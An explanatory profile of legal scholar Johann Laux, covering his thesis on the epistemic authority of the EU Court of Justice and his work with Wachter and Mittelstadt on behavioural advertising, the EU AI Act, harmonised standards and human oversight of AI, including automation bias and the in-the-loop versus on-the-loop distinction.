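# Johann Laux: legal scholar of AI regulation at the Oxford Internet Institute

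## Who is Johann Laux, and how did he come to Oxford?

Johann Laux is a German-trained lawyer and social scientist who studies how law can govern artificial intelligence (AI). He is Departmental Research Lecturer in AI, Government and Policy at the Oxford Internet Institute (OII), the University of Oxford department that studies the internet and society. There he leads the Emerging Laws of Oversight project, which examines human oversight (the monitoring of AI systems by people who can intervene) and how law can make it effective.

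His doctorate was about judges. It starts from the worry that giving a person the power to decide does not make the decision a good one, a worry that returns in his later work on AI.

### From Hamburg to Oxford

Laux, born in 1984, took law degrees at the University of Hamburg in 2008 and 2010. He studied philosophy at King's College London and completed an MSc in politics and government at the London School of Economics in 2013. *Public Epistemic Authority* (Laux, 2022), his published thesis, gives these dates but none for King's. He writes in Oxford Sparks' *Johann Laux* that he worked as a journalist at Monocle, the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung and Die ZEIT before his academic career.

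He wrote his doctorate at Hamburg under Peter Niesen and Markus Kotzur. From 2016 to 2018 he was a visiting researcher at the law school of the University of California, Berkeley, where Christopher Kutz had invited him to join a research group. He also spent time at the Court of Justice of the European Union, the institution he was writing about. The Jean Monnet Program's *Johann Laux*, a profile from New York University, mentions an internship there, and in the preface to the book he thanks Juliane Kokott and Eleanor Sharpston for a research stay in their cabinets, the small teams that work for individual members of the court. Alongside his research, he belonged to Amnesty International's first Digital Verification Corps, and in 2018 he published an article on online video as evidence at the International Criminal Court.

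The Hamburg law faculty accepted Laux's thesis in December 2018, and he received the doctorate in 2019. That year he was also an Emile Noël Fellow at New York University's School of Law and started as a postdoctoral researcher at the OII. The Conversation lists him in the institute's Governance of Emerging Technologies Programme. His co-authors in Oxford included Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt.

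His next post was a British Academy Postdoctoral Fellowship (grant PF22\220076). The British Academy (2022) announced 45 of these three-year fellowships on 26 August 2022, which are meant to help early-career scholars towards a permanent post. Its *Postdoctoral Fellowship Awards 2022* lists Laux's oversight project, in which he planned to combine legal analysis with statistical tests of how human overseers perform. The Oxford Internet Institute's *The Emerging Laws of Oversight* dates the project from September 2022 to February 2026, about half a year longer than the standard fellowship.

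The lectureship followed, but the OII gives no start date for it. It probably began in 2024 or later, because *Johann Laux, Dr*, from the Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin, mentions a fellowship he has held since 2024 at the GovTech Campus in the same city and still calls him a British Academy fellow. The University of Oxford's *Dr Johann Laux* also gives the older title. The OII's profile is the newest of these, so "lecturer" is the title to use.

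It is unclear whether Laux is still affiliated with HIIG, which lists him as a former associated researcher, while the OII says he is a research affiliate there. The OII also says he "leads" the oversight project, although its official end date was in February 2026. He may well be continuing the work under the same name.

### The thesis: Public Epistemic Authority

"Epistemic" means "to do with knowledge". A public epistemic authority, in Laux's sense, is an institution that a political community sets up and empowers because it expects the people inside to get certain questions right more often than others would. Central banks and courts are examples. Laux (2019) extends the argument to international courts in general in *Public Epistemic Authority*, a working paper that shares the book's main title. He argues that if an institution is given power because of its expected competence, anyone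 assessing whether that power is legitimate can start by checking the competence.

The Court of Justice of the European Union needs this kind of defence because its judges can set aside laws that an elected parliament has passed, though no voter chose them. Laux asks whether the judges, as an institution, are good at their job. He thinks scholars of international courts have neglected this question, which is separate from whether the judges have a moral right to set aside laws and whether the public believes they do. He remarks in the book that if states only wanted a court to end their quarrels, an umpire with a fair coin would do. States appoint trained lawyers because they want to know whether somebody has broken the law. The answer is a judgment, which, unlike a preference, can be correct or incorrect. So it makes sense to ask how often a court answers correctly, and whether it does better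 than the parliament or national court whose decision it replaces.

For the moral part of his argument, he turns to the philosopher David Estlund, who holds that a form of government must be acceptable to all reasonable points of view and must choose just policies more often than chance and more often than its rivals. He does not claim that competence alone gives anyone a right to rule, which would be an argument for government by experts. In the working paper, he leaves the full defence of combining Estlund's two requirements for elsewhere.

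#### Three judges are better than one, sometimes

Lawyers usually assess a court judge by judge. The American legal scholar Scott Brewer took this approach to an extreme. He argued that a judge without scientific training who defers to an expert witness ends up with beliefs that are true only by accident, so the same person should have both legal authority and scientific expertise. Laux finds this remedy impractical and questions whether a bachelor's degree in a science would be enough to keep up. He also thinks Brewer should have focused on the court rather than the individual judge. Courts like the one in Luxembourg decide in panels, and a panel can be more reliable than any of its members.

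The mathematics goes back to the Condorcet Jury Theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. In an invented example, three judges vote on whether a company broke the law, and each is independently right 70% of the time. The chance that all three are right is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343, and the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. With five such judges the figure is 83.7%, and it approaches 100% as the panel grows.

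The result depends heavily on the judges being independent, meaning that one judge's mistake must not make another's more likely. If two of the three follow the third, the panel is right 70% of the time, the same as that judge alone. The judges must also be right more than half the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time, and enlarging the panel lowers that further.

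Laux therefore pairs the mathematics with psychology. In his Comparative Test of Legitimacy, he uses models of this kind to compare institutions, or different designs of the same institution. In his Behavioral Test, he looks for biases and other distortions among the decision-makers, since a bias that all the judges share means their errors are not independent. The book also has a conceptual test, which he applies to the court's role. For Luxembourg, he draws on a 2016 study by the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, who found that more than 65% of the judges had worked in government before their appointment. Zhang also reported that weaker judges depend more heavily on their legal secretaries, whom the court recruits from a fairly closed social network. Both findings are reasons to doubt that the judges' errors are independent, though neither proves that the judges make the same mistakes.

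A second result, from Lu Hong and Scott Page, is that under certain conditions a random selection of sufficiently capable people solves problems better than a team of the best individuals, because a varied group has more approaches to try. On this view, a new judge who thinks differently can add more than a slightly better one who thinks like the rest. But Laux notes that the judges usually sit in chambers of three or five, and in groups that small the best performers will probably beat the most diverse ones, unless the best are all alike.

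#### How can anyone tell when a court is right?

This seems to me the hardest problem for the thesis, or at least it would be for any reader who wanted numbers from it.

Often there is no known right answer to check a decision against. Without new evidence, for example, only another trial can settle whether a defendant was guilty, and that trial may go wrong too. The political theorist Jon Elster concluded that designers of institutions should limit themselves to removing the worst distortions, such as well-documented biases. Laux wants more than that, and uses the theorems as a benchmark for what a group could achieve under good conditions. This doesn't require knowing the right answer in any particular case. Critics such as the philosopher Jason Brennan object that a model alone cannot establish how wise a real group is. Laux grants that models guarantee nothing, calls his paper exploratory,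 and assumes for the sake of argument that the theorems apply to real courts.

Reasonable people disagree about values, such as what fairness requires, and it is not obvious that one side is wrong. Laux answers that many legal principles depend partly on facts, so a court can apply them well or badly even if the values behind them are neither true nor false. His example is the precautionary principle, which allows lawmakers to act against a possible danger before the science is complete.

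In the Afton Chemical case of 2010, the court considered whether EU lawmakers could restrict MMT, a metallic fuel additive that they suspected of harming health and damaging cars. The producer argued that the evidence was insufficient. No public body had assessed the additive, and studies from the car industry and from the additive's producers reached very different conclusions. The judges upheld the limits as a precaution. As Laux reads the case, they asked whether the lawmakers' assessment was good enough to rely on, rather than trying to work out for themselves how dangerous MMT was. He sees institutional reasons for judges to defer in such cases.

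In Google Spain, the 2014 case behind the "right to be forgotten", the judges by contrast had no earlier assessment by lawmakers to defer to, and made the first one themselves. A man wanted Google to stop linking searches for his name to old newspaper notices about an auction over his social security debts. The judges had to weigh his privacy against Google's business interests, the public's interest in finding information and the special interest the public may have in prominent people. Laux asks how reliably a handful of judges can predict the effects of restricting access to online information, though he does not argue that they got it wrong. He also asks whether they would have done better to draw on the reasoning of the European Court of Human Rights.

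#### What he proposes for the court in Luxembourg

Laux's clearest recommendation is that the EU, when choosing judges, should consider what each new judge would add to the abilities already on the bench. Since 2010 a panel of jurists has given an opinion on every candidate a member state puts forward. By early 2018 it had delivered 147 opinions. Fourteen were unfavourable, all on candidates for a first term. The panel examines each person's legal ability, experience and languages, but it expressly does not consider how the candidate would fit into the composition of the court, which Laux thinks matters most. He also sees a merit in the rule that every member state supplies a judge, because it brings in people from different legal traditions. That could be worth more than hiring the best applicants from a single European market.

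It is less clear how far he would go beyond this. His research plan listed non-lawyers on the bench, published dissenting opinions and transferring some tasks to the European Parliament as ideas "to be discussed (not necessarily endorsed)". In the book's table of contents, the titles of the sections on non-lawyers and on greater use of experts both end in question marks. Judges from several countries can still all be lawyers, so an economist might well help a chamber with a case that depends on economics. But the member states would have to amend the treaties to change the court's design, and Laux is uncertain about the prospects of that.

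So in the book, Laux also offers three principles that judges could adopt on their own: democratic restraint, technocratic deference and judicial activism. Broadly, he argues that how strictly judges review a decision should depend on how reliable they are compared with whoever made it. They should hold back where a parliament or an expert agency is likely to know better.

It is hard to establish who knows better. If the 701 members of an imaginary parliament vote independently and each is right 51% of the time, the majority is right about 70% of the time, which is worse than the three judges above. If each is right 55% of the time, the majority is right more than 99% of the time. Whether the judges should defer therefore depends on a difference of four percentage points, which nobody knows how to measure. Laux acknowledges that the theorem alone is not enough to compare groups of different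 size and ability, but he proceeds as if such comparisons were feasible. His framework is therefore more useful for improving a given court, where one can look for shared biases and missing skills, than for ranking courts against parliaments.

### The AI Act in outline

In Oxford, Laux turned from the EU's court to its legislation, above all the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. The European Commission proposed this general law on AI in 2021, and the EU adopted it in 2024. It divides AI systems by risk. It bans nine practices, including social scoring. Among permitted systems, the high-risk class has the strictest duties. The Commission's *AI Act* includes software for sorting CVs, scoring exams and rating credit in this class. Some other systems have only transparency duties, and most have few or none.

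A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and places it on the market or puts it into service. A deployer, such as an employer or a public office, uses it under its own authority. Before marketing a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. The provider can often do this assessment itself. Providers who follow harmonised standards, the technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, are presumed to comply.

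Those standards are late, which is one reason the EU amended the Act in 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes mostly cosmetic and thinks the EU only bought time. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas of use, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

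## What did he work on with Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt?

Sandra Wachter is a lawyer and Brent Mittelstadt is a philosopher who works on data ethics. Both are professors at the OII, where they lead the Governance of Emerging Technologies programme. Laux joined the programme, which studies the legal, ethical and social aspects of AI and other new information technologies. Wachter and Mittelstadt had already worked on how to explain automated decisions. One of their proposals was the "counterfactual explanation", which tells people what would have changed the result. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that it would have granted the loan if her income had been £3,000 higher.

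With Laux they wrote first about online advertising and then about the AI Act.

### Advertising to people's weak spots

Online behavioural advertising uses what people do on the internet to infer what they are like, and picks adverts to match. This can be useful, since a runner may want to hear about running shoes. In *Neutralizing Online Behavioural Advertising* (2021), Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt were concerned with inferences about people's weaknesses. They cite research in which more extroverted investors tended to pay more for financial assets and buy more of them when they were overpriced. An advertiser who believes that somebody is in an extroverted state of mind could choose that moment to offer them an investment (University of Oxford, 2021).

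Adverts that exploit a person's inferred irrationality do less damage if the person also sees other offers. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt called adverts that don't do this "non-personalised outside options", and argued that they become harder to see when a few companies dominate the trade in advertising space. They wanted judges and consumer authorities to take market power into account when applying the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, an EU consumer law from 2005, but did not ask for a ban.

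The Directive protects the "average consumer" from practices that distort their decisions, but it generally treats that consumer as more or less rational, so it is hard to object when a company exploits an irrational habit. Laux and his co-authors found a solution in the Directive itself. When a trader targets a particular group, a court can judge the practice by its effect on the average member of that group. If the advertiser chose these people because its data predicted they would make a certain mistake, the court can assume that the average member will make it. Hiding the alternatives could then count as a misleading or aggressive practice.

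The argument is neat because it uses the advertiser's own targeting as evidence against the advertiser. But the court would need to know how the advertiser chose its audience, and outsiders rarely know that. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt also assume that targeting influences people, though they treat its effectiveness as an open question.

Independent auditors could give outsiders a better view. The EU's Digital Services Act, which the Commission proposed in December 2020 alongside the Digital Markets Act, makes very large platforms pay for yearly audits. In *Taming the few* (2021), Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt warned of "capture", where auditors come to serve the companies they are supposed to check. An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, especially when there are only a few big customers and losing one is expensive.

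### An index for what each person sees

If outside options matter, a regulator needs a way to tell whether people see them. *The Concentration-after-Personalisation Index (CAPI)* (2022) proposes one. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt wrote it with Fabian Stephany, an economist, and Chris Russell, a computer scientist.

They started from the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index, which competition authorities use to measure how concentrated a market is. It is the sum of the squared market shares. Four firms with 30%, 30%, 20% and 20% of a market give 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.26, and a monopoly gives 1. The new index does the same for each consumer separately, with shares of the adverts that person saw in place of shares of sales, and then takes the average. If person *i* saw *a*ᵢⱼ adverts from seller *j*, and there are *n* people, then

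CAPI = (1/*n*) × Σᵢ Σⱼ (*a*ᵢⱼ / Σₖ *a*ᵢₖ)²

(The printed formula for one person's score has an extra 1/*n*. This must be a slip, as the authors' own examples leave it out.)

Here is an invented example. Three shops sell mattresses, and nine people each see twelve mattress adverts.

| What people see | Index for all adverts together | CAPI | Variance of personal scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone sees four adverts from each shop | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
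| One person sees a single shop, the other eight see all three equally | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.04 |
| Everyone sees a single shop, three people per shop | 0.33 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, the ordinary index shows three sellers with equal shares, though each person in effect faces a monopoly. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt call this a "targeting pocket". They also look at the variance, which measures how much the personal scores differ, because one person in that position hardly changes the average, as the middle row shows.

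Laux and his colleagues had no real advertising data, so they simulated 1,000 consumers and three mattress sellers. Dreamy advertises to a random half of the consumers and MyMattress to a chosen half. SleepTight targets only a tenth, people it knows to be bad at working out delayed costs, and offers them loans to buy its mattresses. When SleepTight enters the market, the variance rises from 0.056 to 0.069, which the researchers take as the sign of a targeting pocket.

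Their own set-up doesn't support this. SleepTight's 100 targets all belong to the half that MyMattress also targets, so each of them sees at least two sellers, and about half see all three. The roughly 450 people who see only one seller are outside this group. The variance rose because SleepTight's targets saw more variety than most other people. A regulator can therefore infer from a jump in the variance that some group sees an unusual mix of adverts, but would have to look at the personal scores to find out whether that group is trapped.

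As a remedy, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt propose "noise", or showing people some adverts at random. In their simulation, 40% noise cuts the variance between groups by 96%, while MyMattress loses 14% of its click-through rate and SleepTight 29%. Dreamy loses nothing because it never targeted anyone. But they assumed that between 25% and 100% of people click on an advert, and they note that real rates are probably below 1%, so the 40% figure applies only to the simulated market. The method could still work in a real market if regulators could get records of which adverts each person saw. They hoped that the advertising registers planned under the Digital Services Act would supply enough data.

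### Is an acceptable risk enough for trust?

*Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2023) examines the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act. The Commission wanted people to use AI more, and in 2020 it had named lack of trust as a main obstacle. A legislator can try to make AI trustworthy and hope that people notice, but cannot order them to trust it.

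Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt then examined what "trustworthy" meant in the proposal. The Commission banned practices with "unacceptable" risks and required any remaining risk in a high-risk system to be "acceptable". A conformity assessment before sale was supposed to ensure a high level of trustworthiness. In effect, a system was trustworthy if someone, usually the provider that wanted to sell it, had judged its risks acceptable. The proposal defined no role for the citizens whom the system would assess.

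Laux and colleagues object that deciding what is "acceptable" is a value judgement, and that technical expertise doesn't entitle anyone to make it for everybody else. They also think providers and public bodies have to keep earning trustworthiness through checks, communication and accountability, so labelling a complex system "trustworthy" before anyone has used it makes little sense. People can trust what they shouldn't, and even a deserved label may not produce trust, since groups that have suffered discrimination may have good reasons to distrust signals that others accept.

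The complaint about labelling is slightly unfair to the Commission, because its proposal already required providers to manage risks throughout a system's life and to monitor it after sale. But the provider also does that work, so the objection about who judges still applies.

Most of what they criticised is still in the 2024 law. Article 9 requires that the remaining risk be "judged to be acceptable", the preamble connects trustworthiness with an assessment before sale, and many providers can do that assessment themselves. The main improvement is that the people affected can complain to a supervisory authority and, for many decisions based on high-risk systems, ask for an explanation.

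#### What the research on trust could and couldn't tell them

Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt supported their argument with a literature review, limited to AI in the public sector, where people often can't choose another supplier. They searched two databases in April 2022 and found 541 different papers. They kept 109 after reading titles, keywords and abstracts, and 71 after a closer look. Of these, 38 were mainly normative (about what ought to make AI trustworthy) and 33 mainly empirical. They discuss in detail only the 13 normative and nine empirical papers that seek to explain citizens' trust in institutions.

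The empirical results are mixed. Kennedy and colleagues found that people gave more weight to advice from algorithms than to advice from humans, including experts, though they still wanted a trained person involved. Yalcin and colleagues found that US residents trusted human judges more, and were less willing to take a case to court if an algorithm would decide it. In Japan, Aoki found that people trusted a government chatbot more on sorting waste than on raising children. None of the empirical studies had participants from the EU, which makes it harder to predict how an EU law will affect trust.

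Another of Aoki's experiments is the most relevant to Laux's later work. More people trusted an AI-assisted nursing-care plan over one made without AI if they learned that a human was still involved in the decision. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt point out that this assurance might raise trust even when the human has little or no effect on the result, so a provider could benefit from adding useless oversight.

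They recommend more specific rules or standards for particular sectors, because one general law can't reflect how differently people feel about waste and parenting. They also want the public to have more say, but are vague about how. The Regulatory Review credits them with the idea of putting laypeople on a risk-assessment board, which is more specific than anything in the article. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt acknowledge that most citizens don't know enough to judge an AI system, but suggest that people can judge whether its developer is willing to let outsiders review it.

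This only works if the outsiders are independent, which brings back the worry about capture. Under the AI Act, the outside assessors are "notified bodies". They charge a fee, and both the proposal and the final law generally let providers choose which one to hire. An instruction to be impartial may not outweigh the wish for repeat business. This seems to me the strongest part of the paper, because the incentive exists however one defines trust.

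#### Can a law create trust at all?

Ho and Caals (2024) are more sympathetic to the Act in *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment of Trust*. Nobody has time to assess every system, and in their view trust doesn't require it. The Act divides the work of checking among providers, deployers and authorities, and people can rely on its requirements as "proxies of trustworthiness" instead of investigating each system themselves.

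This is a fair description of how people trust most complicated things. But Ho and Caals also give the example of a patient who distrusts a hospital with complete and up-to-date procedures because she doubts that the staff follow them or care about her. Under the Act, too, a proxy is only as reliable as the people who check it, and Laux and his co-authors doubt that those people will be independent enough.

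*Regulating for trust* (2023) sorts 16 factors that affect trust in AI by how far regulation can influence them. Rules about which tasks AI may perform are more likely to change trust, while measures to make people aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's suggestions, have a more limited effect. So law can probably influence trust, but through some factors more than others. This is compatible with the other 2023 paper, which only expresses doubt that the AI Act could do so by itself.

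### Who decides what "fair" means?

The AI Act leaves much of the detail to harmonised standards. The EU had long used these for product safety, but according to *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, it had never used them to certify respect for fundamental rights. In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards for AI.

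In *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default* (2024), Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt asked what standards bodies should do about "hard normative questions", such as which trade-offs between competing interests are acceptable. To take an invented example, if a recruitment tool wrongly rejects 5% of qualified men and 8% of qualified women, is the gap too big?

Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt advise against letting a standards body answer this itself, for example by allowing a gap of at most two percentage points. Engineers and company representatives dominate such bodies, and nobody elected them to decide what equality requires. Most experts consulted by the Ada Lovelace Institute saw prohibitive barriers to civil society groups taking part, including the time it takes and the dominance of industry. Even a more mixed group may not agree. The Commission's 52-member expert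 group on AI worked on ethics guidelines for nine months without settling on any absolute limits.

Standards bodies could also look for an existing consensus, for instance in law. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt think this is the most likely course, because the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has done it before. For ISO 26000, its standard on social responsibility, ISO first considered a document that companies could be certified against, but ended up issuing only guidance. The drafters argued over the precautionary principle, which Laux knew from his thesis. Some governments feared that the wording might affect their obligations under international law, and the final text mostly kept to principles that states already accepted.

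ISO has been similarly cautious about AI. Its 2021 report on bias lists ways to measure fairness but does not define it. Companies can be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for managing AI, but they set their own requirements for data quality. For the recruitment tool, a standard of this kind might refer to anti-discrimination law, which rarely gives a number, so the provider would choose one.

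This argument reflects Laux's thesis. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt ask whether a standards body has the right to identify a consensus. They also ask how well it does so compared with other institutions, since it might consult the wrong sources or misread the right ones.

They prefer "ethical disclosure by default". A standard would prescribe tests and documents but no ethical threshold. The recruitment provider would have to measure both error rates and make them available, along with documents such as a description of the training data, an impact assessment and a record of its ethical choices. Employers, applicants, civil society groups, courts and regulators could request the material. People who know the situation and have more right to decide would then make the decision about the three-point gap. Wachter and Mittelstadt had made a similar proposal for discrimination cases, in which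 courts would get a standard set of statistics but still interpret them themselves.

I find this more convincing than the alternatives, though it doesn't solve the problem. Somebody still has to choose the tests, and there are several incompatible ways to measure fairness. The "local" decision-maker may be an employer who wants to fill a job cheaply, and the rejected applicant can't do much with a table of error rates unless a lawyer or an interest group helps her. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt also want more disclosure than the Act requires, but harmonised standards are voluntary, so a provider who dislikes these terms could try to prove compliance in another way.

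Their forecast that standards would avoid precise ethical requirements was not unusual. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) also thought precise standards were difficult to write, because AI is new and complex and harms like discrimination aren't physical.

CEN and CENELEC missed the deadline for finishing the European standards, which *Balancing Security and Privacy* gives as 30 April 2025. In October 2025 they released a first draft for public comment. It covers quality management, or how a provider organises its work, which fits the forecast, although one draft is not much evidence. The EU's postponement of the high-risk duties gives the standards bodies more time, but it doesn't make the ethical questions easier. If the finished standards leave those questions open, providers will answer them first, and then the people who operate the systems. Laux and colleagues expect those operators to get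 the blame when something goes wrong, even though they usually have little influence over how the system works.

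## What does he argue about human oversight of AI?

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The law relies on them to catch errors that technical safeguards miss.

Human overseers often fail to catch AI errors. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. People also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, and reject good advice because it came from an algorithm. Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies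 require. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, consider the evidence mixed, because operators have caught machine errors in some studies and better design can help.

Laux accepts that overseers are fallible. His work on the subject is mostly about what the law and institutions should do about it.

### Building distrust into oversight

In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, Laux (2023) gives two reasons why overseers fail. They may lack competence, for instance because they don't understand the system. They may also have the wrong incentives, because they are short of time, bored or dependent on the company they are checking. The article appeared online in October 2023 and in the journal AI & Society in 2024.

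It contains his first version of the distinction between constitutive and corrective involvement. A "first-degree" overseer takes part in the original decision, like a doctor who chooses a treatment after reading an AI's suggestion. A "second-degree" overseer, such as an auditor or an appeal body, can only correct the decision afterwards. Meta has both, since its moderators decide whether some posts stay online and its Oversight Board hears appeals. In 2022 the board restored a cartoon about the Colombian police that Facebook's partly automated system had removed. The two roles need different skills, since someone who audits a hospital's AI may need statistics more than a full medical education.

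Laux turned to democratic theory to make both kinds of oversight more reliable. The sociologist Piotr Sztompka argued that people can trust democracies because democratic institutions have distrust built into them, through elections, courts and the separation of powers. Laux condensed Sztompka's twelve principles into six for human oversight, mainly with public bodies in mind.

| Principle | What it would require of an oversight scheme |
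| --- | --- |
| Justification | Evidence, preferably from experiments, that the overseers can do the job |
| Periodical mandates | Rotation of outside auditors, so that they don't come to depend on one client |
| Collective decisions | Several overseers, ideally with different backgrounds, and a rule for combining their judgements |
| Limited competence of institutions | Separate oversight bodies with similar technical skills, which can check each other's use of power |
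| Justiciability and accountability | Complaints and appeals for the people affected, and perhaps liability for overseers who fail through intent or negligence |
| Transparency | Public information that laypeople can understand about what the overseers do, how well they do it and whether they use AI themselves |

Some of these principles conflict. Rotation makes it harder for a company to capture its auditors, but a new auditor has to learn the system from scratch. Laux suggests combining some rotation with a minimum level of competence. Liability also has a drawback, which he discusses less. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), the legal scholar Melanie Fink warns that an overseer can become a "liability sponge" who takes the blame for failures that nobody in that position could realistically prevent.

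More overseers are not always better because, as Laux notes, groups can amplify their members' errors. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), which Laux co-wrote with 19 others, works through a hiring scheme with two overseers and identifies a risk that neither would feel responsible.

The AI Act requires at least two people to confirm a match from certain biometric identification systems before anyone acts on it. Laux suggests that this rule may be a protection against bad motives, and says that improving accuracy would take a third person. He may underrate the rule, because two checkers could be better than three if the main danger is accusing an innocent person. If each checker independently accepts 30% of false matches and rejects 30% of true ones, two who must agree accept only 9% of the false matches, while a majority of three accepts 21.6%. The pair also confirms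 fewer of the true matches, 49% compared with 78.4% for the three.

Laux expects every principle that applies to a role to improve its incentives, but he is less certain about the principles' effect on competence. These are theoretical predictions that the article does not test. The principle of justification also faces the problem from his thesis that there is often no agreed right answer to measure competence against, especially on fairness.

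### A duty to be aware of bias

Article 14(4)(b) of the AI Act requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier, a professor of public law, believe that this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They contributed equally to the article.

They think the Act gives this duty to the wrong party, or at least shouldn't give it to the provider alone. The provider controls the system's interface and instructions, but psychologists also link automation bias to tiredness, workload, training and the social environment, which depend largely on the deployer. For example, only the deployer can decide whether an overseer has 20 seconds or ten minutes for each case. Article 26 obliges deployers to appoint competent and trained overseers, and Laux and Ruschemeier read this as including a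 duty to make them aware of the bias. They call that reading plausible, but Article 26 doesn't mention automation bias, so a court could disagree.

Awareness is also hard to prove. Laux and Ruschemeier don't think a warning from the provider is enough, because the Act demands effective oversight. If automation bias occurs despite the warning, it could be evidence that the provider failed in its duty. But an overseer who accepts one wrong recommendation may simply have misjudged a difficult case. Psychologists usually need many decisions to establish a bias, and recreating a workplace for a trial would be slow and expensive. For now, courts would probably have to rely on expert witnesses, who could check the time stamps on decisions for signs of inattention.

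#### Was the shortlist fair?

Even an expert may not know what the unbiased decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier illustrate this with a hiring example from Markus Langer, Kevin Baum and Nadine Schlicker. A provider of recruitment software states that its software will select people from every minority group at no less than 80% of the rate for the most successful group. Ten women and ten men apply, and the software invites three women and four men to an interview. The selection rate is 30% for women and 40% for men, so women are selected at 75% of the men's rate, which is below the threshold.

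The overseer may still judge the process fair. She has to protect the applicants' fundamental rights, so her standard is EU non-discrimination law rather than the provider's number. Courts applying that law have so far relied more on context and intuition than on statistics. The group is also so small that inviting one more woman would have raised the ratio to 100%. If the overseer approves the list, an outsider can't easily tell whether she thought about it or just deferred to the software.

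#### What standards could add

Laux and Ruschemeier propose that harmonised standards should refer to the state of research on automation bias. Providers, and ideally deployers, would then have to keep up with new findings, perhaps using a checklist verified by psychologists. The standards would also cover measures that reduce the bias without raising awareness of it, such as a lighter workload. The "gold standard" might be to test each oversight scheme by experiment, but they doubt that lawmakers or standards bodies would require something so costly for every high-risk system.

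The proposal depends on the quality of the research, and Laux and Ruschemeier acknowledge that nobody knows how automation bias and algorithm aversion interact. Providers that try too hard to prevent automation bias may cause algorithm aversion. A provider that fears a fine has a reason to design its system so that people reject the output too often. Those mistakes then harm the deployer, and an applicant may lose an interview that the software rightly recommended. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the Act, by naming only automation bias, treats wrongly following an AI as worse than wrongly rejecting it, and so puts human autonomy first.

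Standards would not help with systems that are exempted from the high-risk class. A provider of software for education or credit scoring can decide for itself that its system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only checks an assessment that a person has already completed. If people over-rely on the system, it has more influence than the provider assumed, but Article 14 still doesn't apply.

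Following Article 14 of the AI Act also does not guarantee that a person has legally made the decision. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can already be an automated decision if the lender's final decision depends decisively on it, even though a person at the lender formally decides. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that the provider and the deployer could both meet their oversight duties under the AI Act and still make an automated decision under the GDPR.

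### A gate or a switch?

Lawyers and computer scientists often speak of a human "in the loop" or "on the loop", but mean different things by these terms. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), which Laux wrote with Kevin Baum of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, defines them by what would happen without the person. A person is "in" the loop if the process can't produce a decision without them, and "on" the loop if the process runs by default but they can stop or change it.

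On a well-known scale of automation from 2000, a computer at level 5 acts if a person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes the action in time. The move from level 5 to level 6 is one more step towards automation on that scale, but Baum and Laux see it as a change in the person's role, from a gate to a switch.

Corrections can come at different times. A synchronous correction comes early enough to change the current decision, while an asynchronous one changes future decisions, as when an engineer reads a week's logs and adjusts the system. In anticipatory correction, somebody sets limits before the system runs. This differs from ordinary design because the limits are for a particular use, and the person can see how they work in practice and revise them.

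Baum and Laux use a self-driving car to show that one person can have several of these roles. The car needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, so she is a gate for lane changes. It chooses its own route around traffic unless she overrides it, so she is a switch for the route and can correct it synchronously. In an emergency the car brakes faster than she could react, but if she can set the sensitivity of the brakes beforehand, she has anticipatory control over them.

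#### Why clicking "approve" isn't oversight

In 2023 Laux counted a doctor who uses an AI's advice as an overseer. In their later paper, he and Baum count someone as an overseer only if that person has a corrective role and is prepared and able to monitor the system and intervene to reduce its risks substantially.

Someone who must click "approve" before every decision can therefore block any of them, but she adds no scrutiny if she clicks without looking. Sterz and colleagues, whose work Baum and Laux build on, say that an effective overseer needs the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge, self-control and the right intentions. Someone who approves without looking has the power but may have none of the other three. A supervisor who watches closely and never intervenes may be a good overseer, because she would have stopped a bad decision.

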